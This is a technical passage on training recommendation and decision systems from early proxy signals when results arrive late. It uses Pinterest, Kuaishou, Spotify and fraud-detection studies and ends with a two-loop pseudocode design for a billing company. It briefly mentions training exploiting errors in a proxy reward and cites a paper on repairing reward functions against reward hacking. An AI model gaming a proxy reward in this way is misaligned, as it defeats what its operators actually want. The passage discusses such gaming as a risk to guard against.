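where *Y* is the later outcome. This turns a surrogate index into a training target. It needs the same old records as any index, and training can exploit errors in the prediction.

Pinterest used later behaviour to decide which early signals to reward. Wang and colleagues studied people who had used the app on no more than one day in each of the previous two weeks. About 4% of them went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers looked for behaviour on a given day that preceded this increase. Starting from 174 measures of activity, they trained a model to predict who would become more active. Given one person who did and one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher 65–70% of the time.

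Some signals reversed when the researchers adjusted for how many Pins a person had seen. An unusually high number of clicks was a good sign, but an unusually high number *per Pin shown* was a bad one. Saving Pins and exploring related ones in depth were good signs on both measures.

The team then rewarded a recommendation for the useful actions that followed it in the same session:

*R* = *r*₁ + γ*r*₂ + γ²*r*₃ + …

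where *r*ᵢ is the value of the action at step *i* and γ, which is at most 1, gives later actions less credit. In an A/B test, rewarding downloads and screenshots this way raised the number of sessions with a meaningful action by 0.36%. Rewarding later saves raised it by 0.16%, and weekly active users rose by 0.1%.

Pinterest also penalised recommendations that people opened and quickly closed, at first counting any visit shorter than one second. Overall results for the home feed improved, but longer measurement showed declining engagement and retention among users outside Pinterest's core group. The penalty also drew activity away from other parts of the app. The team shortened the limit to half a second for non-core users and retuned the penalty's weight. After these changes, the number of active users trended upward among both core and non-core users.

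Wang and colleagues report small but statistically significant gains. The rise in weekly users is stronger evidence than the rise in meaningful sessions, because saves and downloads count towards both the reward and the session measure. The home-feed tests lasted only three to four weeks. The evidence that deeper sessions bring people back is observational, so it may partly reflect differences between users.

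### Model scores, user feedback or both

The short-video company Kuaishou compared a reward model that combines several goals, a simpler reward based on how long people watch, and both together (*OneRec-V2 Technical Report*, 2025). The simpler reward ranks each viewing time against the same user's times for videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter of a training batch score +1, videos the user marks as disliked score −1, and the rest score 0.

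The table shows changes in Kuaishou's main app relative to its previous recommender.

| Measure | Reward model | User feedback | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in the app | +0.27% | +0.30% | +0.28% |
| Time watching videos | +0.54% | +0.61% | +0.12% |
| Likes | +6.6% | +2.4% | +7.0% |
| Comments | +15.5% | +0.9% | +8.8% |
| Videos saved | +1.9% | +1.4% | +9.7% |

Combining the rewards produced the largest rise in likes and saves but the smallest in watch time. In a lighter version of the app, watch time rose with either reward alone but fell by 0.4% with both. A combined reward can therefore perform better or worse than either of its parts.

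The differences in time spent in the app are tiny, and the report gives no margins of error. All three versions also had a new model architecture, so the improvement over the previous recommender can't all be attributed to the rewards.

The source of the training examples mattered too. When Kuaishou trained on feedback about videos its older system had chosen, comments fell by 5.0% and video views by 0.9%. When it added feedback on the new system's recommendations, comments rose by 6.4% and views by 0.7%.

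Kuaishou released the version that uses only user feedback, to keep the system simpler. The team acknowledges that its method links short-term and long-term value through a fixed rule and does not optimise long-term value directly. In a separate test in which the new system handled every request, likes and comments rose sharply, but views of new videos with little history fell by 45% in the main app. A reward based on watching time doesn't account for the harm of neglecting new videos.

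### Learning from results that are still arriving

New items are difficult for any system that waits for late outcomes, because those outcomes don't exist yet. Spotify faced this problem when recommending new podcasts. It wanted to favour shows that people would return to over two months, but a show released last week had no two-month record.

*Impatient Bandits* (McDonald, Maystre and colleagues, 2023) addresses this with a bandit algorithm, which repeatedly chooses among options and learns only from the ones it has chosen. The reward for recommending a show is the number of days the person listens again in the 59 days after a first listen. The algorithm updates its forecast of this total each day, using patterns learned from older shows.

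With one early measure, the updated forecast is

μ_R + [Cov(*R*, *E*) / (Var(*E*) + *V*/*m*)] × (*e* − μ_E)

*R* is a show's average number of return days over the full period, and *E* is its average over the first ten days. Their means across older shows are μ_R and μ_E. *e* is the observed early average among *m* listeners, and *V* is the variance between listeners. The full algorithm uses matrices to make the same calculation for every observed day at once.

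Suppose older shows average 3.6 return days in total, with a standard deviation of 1.5, and one return day in the first ten days, with a standard deviation of 0.4. The correlation between the two is 0.8, and *V* is 1.6. If the first 40 listeners to a new show average 1.6 early return days, the forecast rises from 3.6 to about 5.0 and its standard deviation falls from 1.5 to 1.05. Unlimited listeners would remove the noise in the early average, but the standard deviation would still be 0.9 because it takes time to see whether listeners keep returning.

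The algorithm chooses a show by Thompson sampling. It draws a random value from each show's forecast distribution and recommends the show with the highest draw. A show with an uncertain forecast sometimes gets a high draw, so the algorithm can still recommend it and gather more data on it.

McDonald and colleagues learned the patterns from 200 shows and replayed listening data from 200 later ones. With enough listeners, eight days of data explained half the variation in a show's average reward, and a month explained 95%. An algorithm that used only whether people returned on the second day did well for about a month, then stopped improving because it had settled on mediocre shows. An algorithm that waited for full results could not learn anything for two months. The new method performed almost as well as a hypothetical algorithm that saw all 59 days of data immediately.

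In an extended version of *Impatient Bandits*, Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues (2025) prove an upper limit on regret, the reward lost by not always choosing the best option. The limit is roughly proportional to exp(−*I*), where *I* measures how much information partial results add about the final reward. In simulations, replacing the patterns from older shows with uninformative starting values made the method perform about as badly as waiting for full results.

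Spotify then ran a two-month A/B test involving hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked shows by

P(first listen | shown) × E[active days over 60 days | first listen]

A show with a 10% chance of a first listen and two expected active days scores 0.2, below a show with a 6% chance and five expected days, which scores 0.3. The control version estimated active days only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, while the new version also used partial records.

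For recently released shows, the new version produced nearly 30% more first listens per recommendation and over 50% more active days. Across all shows on that part of the home page, active days per recommendation rose by 7%, although first listens fell slightly. Spotify has since adopted the method for podcast recommendations.

The test supports the forecasting method more than the bandit, because the tested version ranked shows by their average forecast and didn't deliberately explore. The results also cover only listening that began with a recommendation on that part of the page, so they don't show whether people listened more overall or kept their subscriptions.

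The billing company could use this approach to choose among invoice layouts, with early disputes as the partial results. But Spotify learned from hundreds of older shows, and the company has no comparable history of layouts.

### Keeping fast and slow labels apart

Fraud detection is an older example of combining early and late labels. *Credit Card Fraud Detection and Concept-Drift Adaptation with Delayed Supervised Information* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2015) studies systems that flag risky card payments. Investigators quickly check a small number of alerts. Most other payments get their labels days later, once cardholders have had time to report charges they didn't make.

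The researchers trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed labels, then combined their risk estimates. This produced more accurate alerts than training one model on all the labels. If a bank has 700 recent labels from investigators and 500,000 delayed labels, the investigators' labels make up only 0.14% of the pooled data. Averaging the two models' estimates gives the model trained on the investigators' labels half the weight.

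The two sets also cover different payments. Investigators see only those that already look suspicious, which are the ones the system most needs to rank well. Their labels are newer, so they reflect the latest kinds of fraud. A 2018 follow-up by the same group used more than 75 million transactions from three years. Fraud and detection methods have both changed since then, but pooling can still let a larger set of labels outweigh a small, valuable one.

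In billing, the fast labels outnumber the slow ones. Each month the company gets 10,000 decisions from the clerk and perhaps 300 expert audits. If the clerk removes 500 valid surcharges, auditing 3% of the decisions would correct about 15 of those errors, so a model trained on the pooled labels would still learn to remove the surcharge.

*When Can Proxies Improve the Sample Complexity of Preference Learning?* proposes training in two stages. The developer first trains a model on the plentiful proxy data, then freezes most of it and uses expert data to fit a small adapter that corrects its answers. The paper proves that this reduces the number of expert examples needed if four conditions hold. In the billing example, they are:

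- The expert would treat two cases alike exactly when the clerk would.
- Every pattern of response the expert would give also appears somewhere among the clerk's responses.
- A small number of dimensions can describe the clerk's responses.
- If the clerk treats two cases almost alike, the expert does not treat them very differently.

The amount of expert data needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions still to learn, so a small adapter can greatly reduce it. The paper illustrates the conditions with a student doctor and an experienced one. The student may choose the wrong treatment but can still group patients by the right symptoms. The researchers would not expect the first condition to hold for crowd workers with no medical training.

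The clerk may not be able to see which clients have negotiated a discount, and so would treat some charges alike that the expert would treat differently. An adapter that receives only what the model learned from the clerk can't tell those charges apart. The company would have to give the model the discount records and retrain more of it than the adapter.

### Dividing a late result among many decisions

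A renewal follows about 600 charges, so the company also needs a way to divide the credit or blame. *Seeking Disagreement* (2026), a Stanford course project by Gao, Meng and Blanchet, does this with regression. If *y*ᵢ is the total result for period *i* and *n*ᵢₖ counts how often decision type *k* occurred, the regression fits

*y*ᵢ ≈ θ₁*n*ᵢ₁ + θ₂*n*ᵢ₂ + …

and θₖ estimates the contribution of one decision of type *k*. If each extra ten merged fees went with two more disputes, for example, the regression would assign 0.2 disputes to each merged fee.

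These estimates are noisy when there are few results, so the project adds simpler models that assume some structure and gives each model more weight where its estimated error is lower. Early in training, the simpler models often get more weight. The system also explores decisions for which the models' outputs differ.

The researchers tested this in a simulated advertising problem that revealed only the total profit after every seven decisions. Crediting the whole total to the last decision led to a regret of 536. Regression alone reduced that to 195, and adding the simpler models reduced it to 116. Exploring disagreements did not reduce regret further (118), but it produced more accurate estimates of each decision's value.

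The method also helped in simulations of sepsis treatment and a maze where the only feedback was the final outcome, although the maze results were noisy. The billing company's problem would be harder because it has only 200 renewals a year and no random variation in which clients receive which charges. Clients with many late fees may leave because they are short of money, and the regression would wrongly attribute their departures to the fees.

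### A fast loop inside a slow one

A company can train frequently on early signals and use late results to correct the reward as they arrive. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) tests a similar idea. The method trains a system on a hand-written proxy. People then compare the system's behaviour with that of a reference system, and their preferences are used to correct the proxy. Repeating this process needed fewer comparisons than learning a reward from scratch, and the results matched or beat every alternative tested. The method worked even when the reference system was too poor for methods that rely on staying close to it.

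A version for the billing company could run as follows.

```
SETUP
  old = the current version, which stays unchanged
  new = a copy of old
  reward = C - k × D
      C = predicted probability that a charge is correct,
          given its type and the early signals
      D = predicted probability that the client will dispute it
      k = harm of a dispute, set by managers

EVERY WEEK: FAST LOOP
  for each charge:
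      use old with probability 10% (the holdback group)
      otherwise use new
      log the version, the charge and the clerk's response
  from old and new separately, draw at random:
      35 accepted charges and 10 overridden charges
  have a second reviewer work out each sampled charge blind
  keep a third of these audits for testing only
  score the week's charges with the reward
  train a candidate on the scores, with a limit on its
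      total change since the last slow update
  if the candidate does at least as well as new on the test audits:
      new = candidate

EVERY THREE MONTHS: SLOW LOOP
  compare the audited error rates of old and new
  if new lets through clearly more errors than old:
      restore the last good version and pause the fast loop
  refit C on the training audits, weighting each one by
      1 / its probability of selection
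  refit D on charges that are at least 180 days old
  restart the fast loop once the cause of any rise is fixed
```

The audits would take about 15 hours a week. In three months they would cover 455 accepted charges from each group, enough for a 90% chance of detecting a rise in wrong charges from 2.2% to about 6.6%. They would almost certainly detect a rate as high as September's 9.7%. The company could refit *D* more often by correcting for disputes that haven't arrived yet.

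The slow loop has to learn which kinds of accepted charge are wrong. Changing the overall weight on acceptance would barely help, because accepted charges were 79 percentage points more likely to be correct than overridden ones in March and still 78 points more likely in September.

Suppose 700 of September's 900 missed errors came from 1,000 accepted charges that merged several fees. The quarter's audits would include about 49 such charges, of which about 34 would be wrong. After refitting, *C* would be about 30% for accepted charges with merged fees and 98% for other accepted charges. The fast loop would then do little to reinforce merging fees.

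Until that refit, the system could go through 13 weekly updates with the same faulty reward. The limit on total change is meant to contain the damage. The newest disputes used to fit *D* also concern charges made at least 26 weekly versions earlier. If the company changes the clerk's screen, it should refit *C* without waiting for the next quarter, because an acceptance may no longer mean the same thing.

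When the new version is better, keeping a holdback group on the old version lets more errors through. If training halved missed errors from 2% of charges to 1%, holding back 1,000 charges a month would let through about ten extra errors each month. The holdback also can't be used to measure the effect on renewals, because each client receives charges from both versions.

Both loops depend on the second reviewer. If that reviewer tends to miss the same kind of error as the clerk, *C* will reward that error and the comparison with the old version will not detect it. Disputes might still reveal overcharging, but probably not undercharging.
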